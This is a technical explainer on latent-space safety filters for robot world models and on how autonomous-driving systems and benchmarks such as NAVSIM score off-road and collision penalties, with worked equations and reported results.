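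*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) carries out this analysis inside a world model. Its method, Latent Safety Filters, trains a classifier to recognise failures, then uses the world model's predictions to find the states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

### Learning a margin from labelled images

A margin function $\ell$ is negative inside the failure set and positive outside it. For an obstacle in a known place, engineers usually use the distance to its edge, with a minus sign inside. Nobody can write such a formula for sweets spilling out of a bag, so Nakamura and colleagues train a small network to compute the margin from the latent state. Its training data are images that carry the label "safe" or "failure", and its loss is a hinge loss:

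$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\big(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)\big) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failure}} \max\big(0,\ \delta + \ell(z)\big)$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 1. A safe image with an output of 0.3 then adds 0.7 to its sum, and one with an output of 1.2 adds nothing. A failure image with an output of 0.3 adds 1.3, and training lowers its output until it reaches −1. If $\delta$ were 0, a network that always outputs 0 would have zero loss. The loss averages each sum separately, so a few failures together carry as much weight as thousands of safe images.

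A simulator can supply the labels. For their robot experiment, one of the researchers labelled 1,300 recordings by hand in about two and a half hours, marking the frame in each one at which the failure began. One mark per recording was enough because spilled sweets stay spilled. (A car can leave the road and come back, and driving systems often have other signals to use, such as lane boundaries.)

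The resulting margin is less informative than a true distance. Once an output is beyond $\delta$ on the correct side, the loss stops changing, so an output of 5 need not mean a safer state than an output of 2. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) also points out that such a margin jumps almost abruptly at the edge of the failure set, so it gives little warning as the system approaches. Nakamura and colleagues pass the output through a tanh function, which limits it to between −1 and 1 and gives all clearly safe states nearly the same margin.

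### The safety Bellman equation

The safety value $V$ extends the margin to the future:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the agent will meet from $s$ onward if it acts to keep that margin as high as possible. Because $V(s)$ is a minimum, nothing that happens after a crash can make up for it, whereas an ordinary return adds up rewards, so a long stretch of good driving can outweigh a crash.

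On the loop, let the margin be −1 at X and +1 everywhere else. Start with $V = \ell$ and apply the equation to all states at once, again and again:

1. In the first round, S changes to $\min(1, -1) = -1$, because X is its only successor. Nothing else changes.
2. In the second round, A could change, because S is one of its successors. But B still has the value 1, so A gets $\min(1, \max(1, -1)) = 1$.
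3. The third round changes nothing, and the calculation is finished.

| State | Margin | Safety value | In the failure set | In the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, G | +1 | +1 | no | no |
| S (skid) | +1 | −1 | no | yes |
| X (off the road) | −1 | −1 | yes | yes |

The classifier flags only X, while the value flags both X and S. The value also identifies the right action at A, which is the one that leads to the higher-valued successor.

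The solution reached can depend on the starting values. A value of −1 for every state would also satisfy the equation, since each state on the loop would count as unsafe because the next one does. A network trained to make its outputs consistent with the equation could therefore settle on a wrong answer. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the usual remedy, a discount factor that makes repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting values.

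### What discounting hides

The discounted equation mixes the current margin into the value:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

At X the value is still −1. At S it is $(1-\gamma) - \gamma = 1 - 2\gamma$, or −0.8 for $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the skid were longer, with several states in a row that all lead to X. Each step back from the wreck multiplies the old value by $\gamma$ and adds $1-\gamma$, so a doomed state $k$ steps from failure has

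$$V = 1 - 2\gamma^k$$

| Steps to failure | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −0.88 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.04 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| 20 | +0.76 | −0.64 | −1.00 |
| 70 | +1.00 | +0.01 | −0.99 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a car that will certainly crash in seven steps is classified as safe. The error always overstates safety, because the current margin is never lower than the worst margin still to come, so mixing it in can only raise the value.

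A designer can compensate by also treating values slightly above zero as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, $\gamma = 0.9$ detects doomed states up to 11 steps before failure instead of 6. If the values were exact, the threshold could be almost 1, because every safe state on the loop has a value of exactly 1, but a trained network's outputs are too noisy for that.

The other remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ closer to 1. Nakamura and colleagues use 0.9999, which detects doomed states up to 6,931 steps before failure. But a higher $\gamma$ slows convergence. Each round of updates is guaranteed only to multiply the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so halving the error can take 7 rounds at 0.9 and about 6,900 at 0.9999. A common compromise is to start with a lower $\gamma$ and raise it during training.

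Even with a perfect discount factor, networks trained to predict failures would still give much less warning than is possible. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a humanoid robot's falls and collisions under a fixed walking policy, and measured how much of the possible warning time each network gave. With the discounted equation, it was about 22% on all three simulated tasks. Removing the discount raised this only to between 22% and 26%, so the discount explains little of the shortfall. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the one-step update, which passes information about a failure back one state at a time and adds the network's own errors at each step.

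Their version takes the worst margin over a random stretch of the recording, up to 200 steps long, and uses the network's estimate only at the end of that stretch, or not at all. In simulation, it gave 98% or more of the possible warning time. On the real robot, it gave 81% for balance and 74% for collisions, against 62% and 14% for the discounted equation. Every method had only 2,000 training steps, so a one-step method might catch up with longer training. The drawback of longer stretches is that they show only what one policy did. If that policy always turned into the skid at A, the network would label A unsafe even though a better driver could still turn to B.

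*Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs a discounted value that keeps the boundary at zero, for tasks where the agent must reach a target and avoid failure on the way. The simplest version multiplies a margin $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, which shrinks it but can't change its sign. A doomed state $k$ steps from failure would then have the value $-\gamma^k$. This is always negative, but for distant failures it is so close to zero that a network could easily get the sign wrong.

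### How close a latent filter comes to the true unsafe set

Nakamura and colleagues use the safety value to filter the actions of any other controller. When the controller proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it executes the action of a safety policy, which is trained to keep the value as high as possible. They train both the value and the safety policy entirely on imagined rollouts that start from recorded images, so training causes no further accidents.

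Their first test uses a Dubins car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car drives at 1 metre per second, chooses between left, right and straight ahead 20 times a second, and has to avoid a circular obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it is heading straight for the middle of the obstacle, it must start turning at least 1.03 metres from the centre. The last half metre before the obstacle, about ten steps, is therefore unsafe even though the car has not yet crashed. With margins of ±1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, only about the last six of these steps would be recognised as unsafe.

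The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, with camera images and the car's heading as input. The problem is small enough for an exact solution on a grid, so the researchers could check the learned values against the truth. They also trained a second filter with the same method but gave it the car's true position and the true margin:

| Share of all states | Filter with true state | Filter with latent state |
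|---|---|---|
| Safe, and classified as safe | 77.1% | 75.9% |
| Unsafe, but classified as safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe, but classified as unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe, and classified as unsafe | 20.9% | 21.7% |
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |

The F1 score combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Here it measures how well the filters find safe states, which are the large majority. The score for unsafe states, calculated from the same figures, would be about 0.96 with the true state and 0.95 with the latent state. The latent-state filter misses about 1% of the unsafe states, compared with 5% for the true-state filter, but it raises more false alarms.

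The filter must avoid danger as well as recognise it. From 250 starting states where an exact controller can stay safe, the latent filter's safety policy kept the car out of the obstacle in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a policy given the true state.

### A world model without right turns

Nakamura and colleagues then repeated the training with recordings in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The new filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The obstacle was the same, but the unsafe set depends on what the agent can do, and this world model had no data on right turns.

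In an extreme case, the recordings of the loop never contain the move from A to B. The only known move from A then leads into the skid, so A gets the value −1. G leads only to A, C only to G and B only to C, so they also become unsafe, and the filter would reject the entire road.

A gap in the data can also make a filter underestimate danger. If no recording shows what happens after S, the model might predict that the car stays there, and the filter would classify S as safe. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures. Other filters, such as the one in *When World Models Lie* (2026), are designed to account for wrong predictions.

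### Toppling blocks

In the second test, a simulated robot arm has to lift a green block from the narrow space between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but neither may fall over, so a rule against collisions would be useless. The basic controller is a DreamerV3 agent that is rewarded for lifting the green block and penalised for knocking over a red one.

The researchers replayed a sequence of actions known to end badly. The classifier recognised the failure at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen over. The safety value had already turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. This is again the difference between S and X, but obtained from camera images and without anyone labelling tipping blocks as a state from which failure is unavoidable.

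The controller with only the penalty knocked over a red block in 18 of 50 trials (36%), and adding the filter reduced this to 10 (20%). Safe lifts of the green block rose from 64% to 80%. With so few trials, chance could account for part of the improvement. The filter should have prevented the remaining failures too, and 80% is well below the 96% safe starts of the Dubins car.

### A bag of Skittles

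The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles lying on a table, with the rule that no sweets may fall out. The world model was *DINO-WM*, trained on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled sweets. A person steered the arm by remote control. The filter overrode the movement when the person pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, slowed the arm when they swung the bag from side to side, and didn't interfere when they lifted the bag by its open end.

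To test the filter without a person, the researchers trained a bad controller. They gave it 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by the closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing could fall out. Without the filter, this controller spilled sweets from an open bag in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those runs lost a single Skittle each, and the worst lost 24% of the contents. A good controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

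The same filter prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's. For one of them, it began to override the movement before the spill, but too late to prevent it. M&M's bags are stiffer than Skittles bags, and their contents have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder gives the unfamiliar bags latent states similar to those of Skittles bags because they look alike, and that the dynamics model predicts they will also move alike. These tests replayed a single recorded movement, so they can't show how often the filter fails on other bags.

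### Lowest margin or expected risk

An older approach estimates the probability of failure. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) introduced a critic of this kind under the name SQRL. It learns from a signal $c_t$ that is 1 if the agent fails at step $t$ and 0 otherwise:

$$Q(z_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\, Q(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

In a deterministic world, a state that unavoidably leads to failure in $k$ steps has $Q = \gamma^k$, and a state from which the agent never fails has $Q = 0$. If outcomes are random, $Q$ averages these values over the possible outcomes, so it estimates the probability of failure, with later failures counting for less. A filter rejects any action whose $Q$ exceeds a chosen limit.

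Nakamura and colleagues trained such a critic on the block task, with the same world model and the same failure classifier:

| Method | Safe success | Red block toppled | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 prevented three of 50 failures and stopped the arm from finishing in another 33 trials. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) also reports that SQRL identified most of the safe states correctly, but that its accuracy depended heavily on the choice of limit. Nakamura and colleagues give results for only one threshold of their own filter, 0.4, so the table doesn't show whether that filter is less sensitive to the choice of threshold.

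The two approaches are closer than their descriptions suggest. If the margin is exactly +1 or −1 and both use the same discount factor, then

$$V = 1 - 2Q$$

where $Q$ is the risk under the safest policy. Inserting this into the risk equation gives the discounted safety equation, and it does so even for random outcomes, because Nakamura and colleagues also average over the world model's possible next states. On this scale, risk limits of 0.1 and 0.05 correspond to safety values of 0.8 and 0.9, which are much stricter than 0.4. That makes the many unfinished trials less surprising, though not the higher number of toppled blocks.

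The safety value differs meaningfully from the risk only when the margin is graded rather than yes or no. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle at a distance of 5 centimetres or 50. Both routes have a risk of zero, but if the margin is the distance in metres, their safety values are 0.05 and 0.5. The safety value can therefore be used to choose the route that stays farther from the obstacle.

Averaging over random outcomes also weakens the claim that $V > 0$ means safe. If an action leads to a wreck with probability 0.1 and is otherwise harmless forever, its undiscounted value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. With a threshold of 0, a filter would accept any such action whose probability of a wreck is below 0.5. Nakamura and colleagues mention the option of using the worst of several sampled predictions instead of the average. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman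 Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, assume an opponent who picks the most harmful disturbance at every step.

They contrast this with constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises its reward while its expected total cost stays below a limit. Such a limit holds only on average. A limit of one crash per hundred trips permits the hundredth trip to end in a crash, and all the crashes may happen at the same bend. If every quantity were exact, the guarantees would be:

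| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Limit on expected total cost | The average over many runs stays below the limit |
| Risk critic without discounting | From this state, the probability of failure stays below the limit |
| Safety value, no random outcomes | From this state, the agent can avoid failure forever |
| Safety value, worst disturbance | The same, for every disturbance the model allows |

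None of the trained systems has these guarantees, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can each be wrong. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances.

### Using an image to define what to avoid

A latent safety filter knows one kind of failure. If the owner of a robot wants it to protect a different part of the table, someone has to label new images and train a new value network. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, replace the classifier with a comparison. The user supplies a picture of what should not happen, the encoder turns it into a latent state $z_c$, and the margin is

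$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos\big(p(z),\ p(z_c)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the margin is lowest when the current state most resembles the picture. The projector $p$ is a small network that learns which resemblances matter. For a Dubins car, Agrawal and colleagues train it so that the cosine falls as the distance between two cars grows. The value network receives both $z$ and $z_c$. In training, the thing to avoid is a randomly chosen recorded image, so the user can later choose a picture without retraining. The discount factor rises from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training.

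The margin no longer has a natural boundary at zero, so the user has to decide how much resemblance counts as failure. Conformal prediction turns examples of that decision into a threshold $\delta$:

1. Collect pairs of images that were not used in training, and have the user label which pairs show the same failure. For the car, these were pairs less than 0.5 metres apart.
2. Keep only those $N$ pairs and compute the margin for each.
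3. Choose an acceptable rate of misses $\alpha$, sort the margins from lowest to highest, and take number $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up, as $\delta$.

With 999 pairs, the threshold is the 900th margin for $\alpha = 0.1$ and the 990th for $\alpha = 0.01$. The higher threshold makes the failure set larger. If a new pair comes from the same source as the calibration pairs and shows the same failure, the comparison will recognise it with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

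This guarantee covers the failure set but not the unsafe set, which depends on the value network. Agrawal and colleagues prove that subtracting $\delta$ from every margin lowers the exact value by the same $\delta$, so the filter can compare the value directly with $\delta$, and changing the threshold doesn't require retraining. But any errors in the learned value remain, including the one from discounting. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms.

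They tested the car with 50 different pictures of places to avoid, and compared the result with a filter trained for one fixed place:

| Filter | F1 score | Unsafe states classified as safe | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed place, latent state | 0.980 | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | 0.971 | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 0.933 | 48.0% | 83.6% |

The F1 scores understate the difference between the filters. AnySafe misses twice as many unsafe states as the fixed filter. Without the projector, it misses almost half of all unsafe states, because similarity between the world model's raw latent states is only weakly related to the car's position.

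The projector can't replace the latent state, however. When the value network received only the projected versions of both states, the share of starts kept safe fell from 92.4% to 50.4%. The projector keeps the car's position but drops its heading. Position is enough to recognise a car that has hit the obstacle, but whether a car just in front of the obstacle can still avoid it depends on which way the car is facing.

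The threshold worked as intended, with the car's minimum distance averaging 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres for calibration distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres. On a real table, an arm swept chocolates with a brush, and a picture showed which area had to stay clear. AnySafe protected an area between the areas covered by two fixed filters, neither of which recognised it as a failure.

The choice of picture is limited. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it resembles images in the world model's training data. The projector for the table was trained on 300 recordings labelled with the positions of the objects, so it can compare a picture of a broken cup with other images only by where the pieces lie. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the approach to failures that the user describes in words.

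### When the latent state omits the hazard

None of these filters can recognise a hazard if the encoder has dropped the information about it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) therefore trains the classifier together with the world model, so that the classifier's loss also changes the encoder. In theory, the latent state keeps the information the classifier needs.

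Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested whether it does. In a simulated maze, a ball had to avoid the walls and one block whose position changed from episode to episode. The block was visible only in the camera image, while the ball's own position and speed were available as separate inputs. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. They calibrated three filters to miss about 2% of all dangerous pushes:

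| Latent state the filter uses | Pairs told apart | Safe pushes refused | Dangerous pushes towards the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| World model trained together with safety labels | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

The first filter produced the same result for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. It still met the overall limit of 2%, because most dangerous pushes involved walls, which don't move. A calibrated filter can therefore have a low overall miss rate and still be almost unable to detect one kind of hazard. Training with safety labels helped surprisingly little. Adding a second encoder worked much better, and it leaves the world model unchanged.

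The difference also affected how many goals the ball reached. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. With the first filter it reached only 39% of those goals, because the filter kept stopping the ball. With the separate encoder it reached 72%, and 7% of episodes ended in a collision. Mootz and colleagues used one maze and one world model, and their 2% limit applies to random pushes like those in the recordings. It need not hold for the pushes a planner proposes, which aren't random.

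## Leaving the road: how driving systems compute the penalty

Leaving the road is one of the easier hazards to define, because a program can detect it from a map and the car's exact position. On a real car, designers must either obtain both the map and the position or train a network to predict the penalty from the latent state.

### The reward in a racing game

The racing game that Ha and Schmidhuber used in 2018 divides each track into tiles. With $N$ tiles, the car earns 1000/$N$ points the first time it touches each tile and loses 0.1 points per frame. A car that covers the whole track in 732 frames therefore scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. Driving on the grass carries no penalty, but a car that leaves the road loses time and sometimes misses tiles. On a track with 300 tiles, a car that takes a shortcut past ten of them misses out on 33 points. A car that leaves the playing field altogether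 loses 100 points, and the episode ends.

The world model had no access to this score. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that frames decoded from its latent states did not show the tiles on the road, even though the score depended on them. This did little harm because the controller trained in the game itself, which counted the tiles. A reward head trained on the same latent states might not have counted them accurately.

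### From the edge of the road to a number

The most detailed of the signals in use is a signed distance field, which assigns each point on the map its distance to the edge of the drivable area. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SV-WAM*, define it as

$$\Phi(u) = D_{\text{non}}(u) - D_{\text{drive}}(u)$$

where $D_{\text{non}}(u)$ is the distance from the point $u$ to the nearest place where the car may not drive, and $D_{\text{drive}}(u)$ is the distance to the nearest place where it may. A point half a metre inside the road has the value 0.5, and a point 30 centimetres outside has −0.3. The field is therefore a margin function, and because its unit is metres, it also shows how close the car is to the edge.

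For each moment of a planned trajectory, Wang and colleagues look up $\Phi$ at the four corners of the car. They turn each corner's distance $d$ into a penalty:

$$\ell(d) = \beta \ln\left(1 + e^{(m-d)/\beta}\right)$$

Here $m$ is a safety margin and $\beta$ sets how gradually the penalty begins. With illustrative values of $m = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.0007 for a corner one metre inside the road, 0.50 for a corner exactly on the edge, and 0.80 for a corner 30 centimetres outside.

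An ordinary average over all corners and moments could hide a brief departure. If one corner position out of 40 has a penalty of 0.8 and the others have none, the average is only 0.02. Wang and colleagues instead use a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \rho \ln\left(\text{average of } e^{\ell/\rho}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the same plan gets a penalty of 0.43.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) uses a cruder signal, the fraction of the car's four corners that lie inside the drivable area. This fraction can take only five values, and a corner one centimetre outside counts the same as a corner one metre outside.

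*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) penalises the car's distance from the centre of its lane, divided by the lane's width. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 0.7 metres off centre loses 0.2 points per step. The penalty starts well before the car reaches the edge of the road, but it does not show where the edge is. A car on a lane line loses 0.5 points whether the line borders another lane or a ditch.

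They therefore add a terminal penalty of 40 points for a crash or for driving off the road. The car earns one point per metre of forward progress, so either event loses it the reward for 40 metres of driving, plus whatever it could have earned had the episode continued.

The driving system in *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) has no world model and scores plans that cover 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre at any point, the whole plan gets a return of −5, however much progress it makes, and the critic adds nothing for what might come afterwards.

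Time to collision is the number of seconds until the car would hit another vehicle or an obstacle if everything kept moving as it does now. It cannot replace a drivable-area term, because a car heading for an empty field has nothing to hit.

### One moment in Xiaomi's reward

Suppose a car has put one front corner over the verge while it is 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second. Three of its four corners are inside the drivable area, so the fraction is 0.75. The time to collision $t_{\min}$ is 20/10 = 2.0 seconds, and Xiaomi's formula gives

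$$r_{\text{ttc}} = -\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{3.0 - t_{\min}}{1.5}\right)\right) = -\frac{1.0}{1.5} \approx -0.67$$

The penalty begins when the time to collision falls below three seconds and reaches its full value of −1 at one and a half seconds. It therefore gives some warning, whereas the fraction of corners doesn't change until a corner is already outside.

Neither signal marks the edge of the unsafe set, the states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, the formula gives −1 when a stationary obstacle is one second ahead, whether the car is travelling at 20 metres per second or 10. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but the obstacle is only 20 metres away, so braking alone cannot prevent the crash. At 10 metres per second, the car needs only 6.25 of the 10 metres available.

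Xiaomi's full reward is a weighted sum of these two terms, a comfort term, penalties of −1 each for a collision and for severe off-road driving, and a progress term. The progress term is the forward distance per step divided by 5, limited to between −1 and 1.

The weights determine whether progress can make up for leaving the road. In this illustration, all the weights are 1 and the drivable-area term is the corner fraction itself. A car that stays on the road for ten steps and advances 2.5 metres per step earns 10 × 0.5 for progress and 10 × 1 for its corners, a total of 15. Another car advances 5 metres per step by taking a shortcut that puts it entirely off the road for one step. It earns 10 for progress and 9 for its corners and loses 1 for leaving the road, so its total is higher, at 18. Raising the weight of the off-road penalty to 5 would lower this total to 14 and reverse the order.

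### When one departure sets the score to zero

NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, avoids this problem by multiplying. It starts from recorded scenes and simulates each planned trajectory, while the other road users move as they did in the recording. *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) describes its Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score, as a penalty term times a weighted average:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

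NC stands for no collision, DAC for drivable-area compliance, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. Each is between 0 and 1. Human drivers in the benchmark's recordings score 100% on no collision, drivable-area compliance and time to collision, 99.9% on comfort and 87.5% on progress, which gives an overall score of 94.8%.

A plan that leaves the road has a DAC of 0, so its score is 0 whatever else it achieves. The following example compares this with a sum in which drivable area is a fourth term with a weight of 2. Both plans avoid collisions and have full marks for time to collision and comfort:

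| Plan | Progress | Drivable area | PDM score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on the road | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Fast, with a shortcut over the verge | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |

Li, Cao and colleagues' results show that a summed reward can reflect failure only weakly. Their agent, which learned from camera images in the driving simulator MetaDrive, reached an average return of 176.5 but completed the task in only 17% of episodes. A better version completed the task in 49% of episodes, almost three times as many, but its return was only 23% higher, at 217.2.

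The product has a drawback for training. A plan that crosses the edge by ten centimetres and one that crosses it by ten metres both score 0, so the score doesn't show which is closer to acceptable. The distance field does, which makes it more useful for correcting a plan. NAVSIM's second version, whose score is called the extended PDM score (EPDMS), also multiplies by terms for driving direction and traffic lights.

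### Penalties calculated from a map

In Xiaomi's training system, the world model generates the camera images and a conventional program computes the penalty. A simple vehicle model calculates where the planned steering and speed would take the car. The program then compares this position with a detailed map and the outlines of obstacles. An error in the generated image therefore cannot directly change the penalty, but the image might show the car safely in its lane when the program has already placed it on the verge.

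Training a driving policy with this reward cut collisions from 12 to 4 across 1,000 test scenes (1.2% to 0.4%). These results provide no evidence about the off-road penalty, because the new policy and both policies it was compared with had an off-road rate of 0.0%.

Wang and colleagues test their drivable-area term separately. They use the distance field as a training loss for the planner, not as a reward, so the correction passes directly from the corners of the car to the planned trajectory. Adding the term raised drivable-area compliance on NAVSIM from 95.6% to 98.6%, removing about two thirds of the departures, and raised the extended score from 87.7 to 90.1. The planner needs the map only during training and afterwards works from six cameras and the car's recent motion.

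### Penalties predicted from the latent state

A network that predicts the penalty from the latent state can score imagined futures without locating the car on a map. It still needs labels during training, and the latent state must encode where the edge of the road is. Lane markings cover few pixels, so reconstruction may lose them, as it lost the diamonds and arrows in Crafter.

Li, Cao and colleagues add extra heads to a DreamerV3 model. One head predicts the distances to the left and right lane boundaries and the car's angle to the lane. Another predicts the relative positions and speeds of up to three nearby vehicles. The simulator supplies the correct values during training. These heads raised success from 17% to 33%, and adding the car's own speed, steering and similar measurements as inputs raised it to 49%. Removing the reward and continuation heads from this full version cut success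 to 18%, so accurate lane distances did not make up for the missing reward prediction.

*End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (2025) introduced WoTE, which uses its world model's predictions while the car is driving. For each candidate trajectory, the world model predicts the latent state of a future bird's-eye view of the scene. A reward model scores the candidates from these predictions, and the car follows the best one. A simulator supplies the training labels. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists WoTE with a PDM score of 88.3 and drivable-area compliance of 96.8% on NAVSIM's first version. WoTE uses laser scans as well as cameras.

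DreamerAD, by Yang and colleagues, uses the reward only to train a driving policy. It builds on Epona, a world model that generates driving video, and scores Epona's latent states without turning them into images. Epona takes 100 computing steps, or about two seconds, to generate each frame. DreamerAD reduces this to one step and 0.03 seconds, so eight imagined frames take about a quarter of a second instead of 16 seconds.

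Yang and colleagues' choice of training trajectories shows how little they trust the world model, Epona, far from ordinary driving. Epona learned from near-expert recordings, in which cars almost always stay close to a sensible path. They warn that such a model can hallucinate when a trajectory deviates widely, generating a future that wouldn't follow from those actions. For instance, it might show a clear road ahead of a car that has steered into a field. A reward model could then give a good score to the wrong future.

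They therefore restrict the trajectories in four steps:

1. Start with a fixed collection of 8,192 trajectories.
2. For each recorded scene, keep those that end within 10 metres of the human driver's end point along the road, within 5 metres sideways, and within 20 degrees of the same heading.
3. Sort the remaining trajectories by their sideways distance from the human's end point.
4. Pick 256 at equal intervals from the sorted list, so that the selection includes large deviations as well as small ones.

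A sideways shift of 5 metres can take a car over the kerb, so the selection can include departures from the road, but none that end far from the human's route.

NAVSIM's simulator scores each trajectory on eight criteria, including collisions and drivable area, every half second up to four seconds. If the car leaves the road after 2.5 seconds, the scores for the first two seconds can still be good, and the later ones show the failure. The reward model learns to predict these scores from the trajectory, the recent past and the imagined latent states. DreamerV3's heads train on states encoded from real images, but there are no real images of trajectories nobody drove, so this reward model trains on the same kind of imagined states that it will later evaluate. Even if a predicted state is wrong, the model may learn to associate it with the correct scores, partly because it also receives the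 trajectory.

The reward for each moment combines the predictions on a logarithmic scale:

$$r = \ln\left(\prod_{i \in \text{safety}} r_i^{w_i} \times \sum_{j \in \text{task}} w_j r_j\right)$$

The safety terms are collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. With a weight of 1, reducing the drivable-area prediction from 0.99 to 0.01 lowers the reward by 4.6, and the task score would have to increase 99-fold to make up for that. The logarithm thus keeps the PDM score's emphasis on safety but still distinguishes a prediction of 0.01 from one of 0.001.

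The policy proposes a trajectory, the system draws similar ones from the selected set, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The main results are below, with the effect of Wang and colleagues' distance penalty for comparison:

| Change | NAVSIM version | Drivable-area compliance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona trained with DreamerAD's reward | 1 | 95.1% to 97.2% | 86.2 to 88.7 |
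| Epona trained with DreamerAD's reward | 2 | 95.7% to 97.2% | 85.1 to 87.7 |
| Distance penalty added to SV-WAM | 2 | 95.6% to 98.6% | 87.7 to 90.1 |

On the second version, DreamerAD's progress mark fell by 0.8 points, so the policy lost a little speed. Because DreamerAD trained on all eight criteria at once, its improvement in compliance cannot be attributed to the drivable-area prediction alone. Both systems also trained on criteria that the benchmark uses for scoring.

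The overall scores in the two papers aren't safe to compare. Yang and colleagues list another planner, DiffusionDrive, at 84.5 on the second version, while Wang and colleagues list it at 88.2. That difference is larger than the improvement from DreamerAD's reward. Yang and colleagues put DreamerAD and WoTE in the same table for the first version, and the two planners are only 0.4 points apart.

*DriveWorld-VLA* also learns to predict simulator scores from imagined bird's-eye views, but it uses the predicted reward $\hat r$ to weight imitation of the human driver:

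$$\mathcal{L} = \hat r \,\lVert a_{\text{planned}} - a_{\text{human}} \rVert^2$$

If an off-road plan has a predicted reward of 0, this term is also 0, so training doesn't correct the plan. The term pulls a plan with a high reward more strongly towards what the human did. *DriveWorld-VLA* reports a PDM score of 91.3 for the complete system, which also includes a vision-language model, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the reward alone.

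### Using uncertainty as a penalty

*Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores actions without off-road labels. It is a video model that gradually turns random noise into a prediction. To score an action, it repeats the prediction with different noise and measures how much the results vary. The reward is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average variance, so it is close to 1 when the predictions agree and falls as they diverge. In tests on Waymo's driving recordings, actions that differed more from the human driver's received lower rewards on average.

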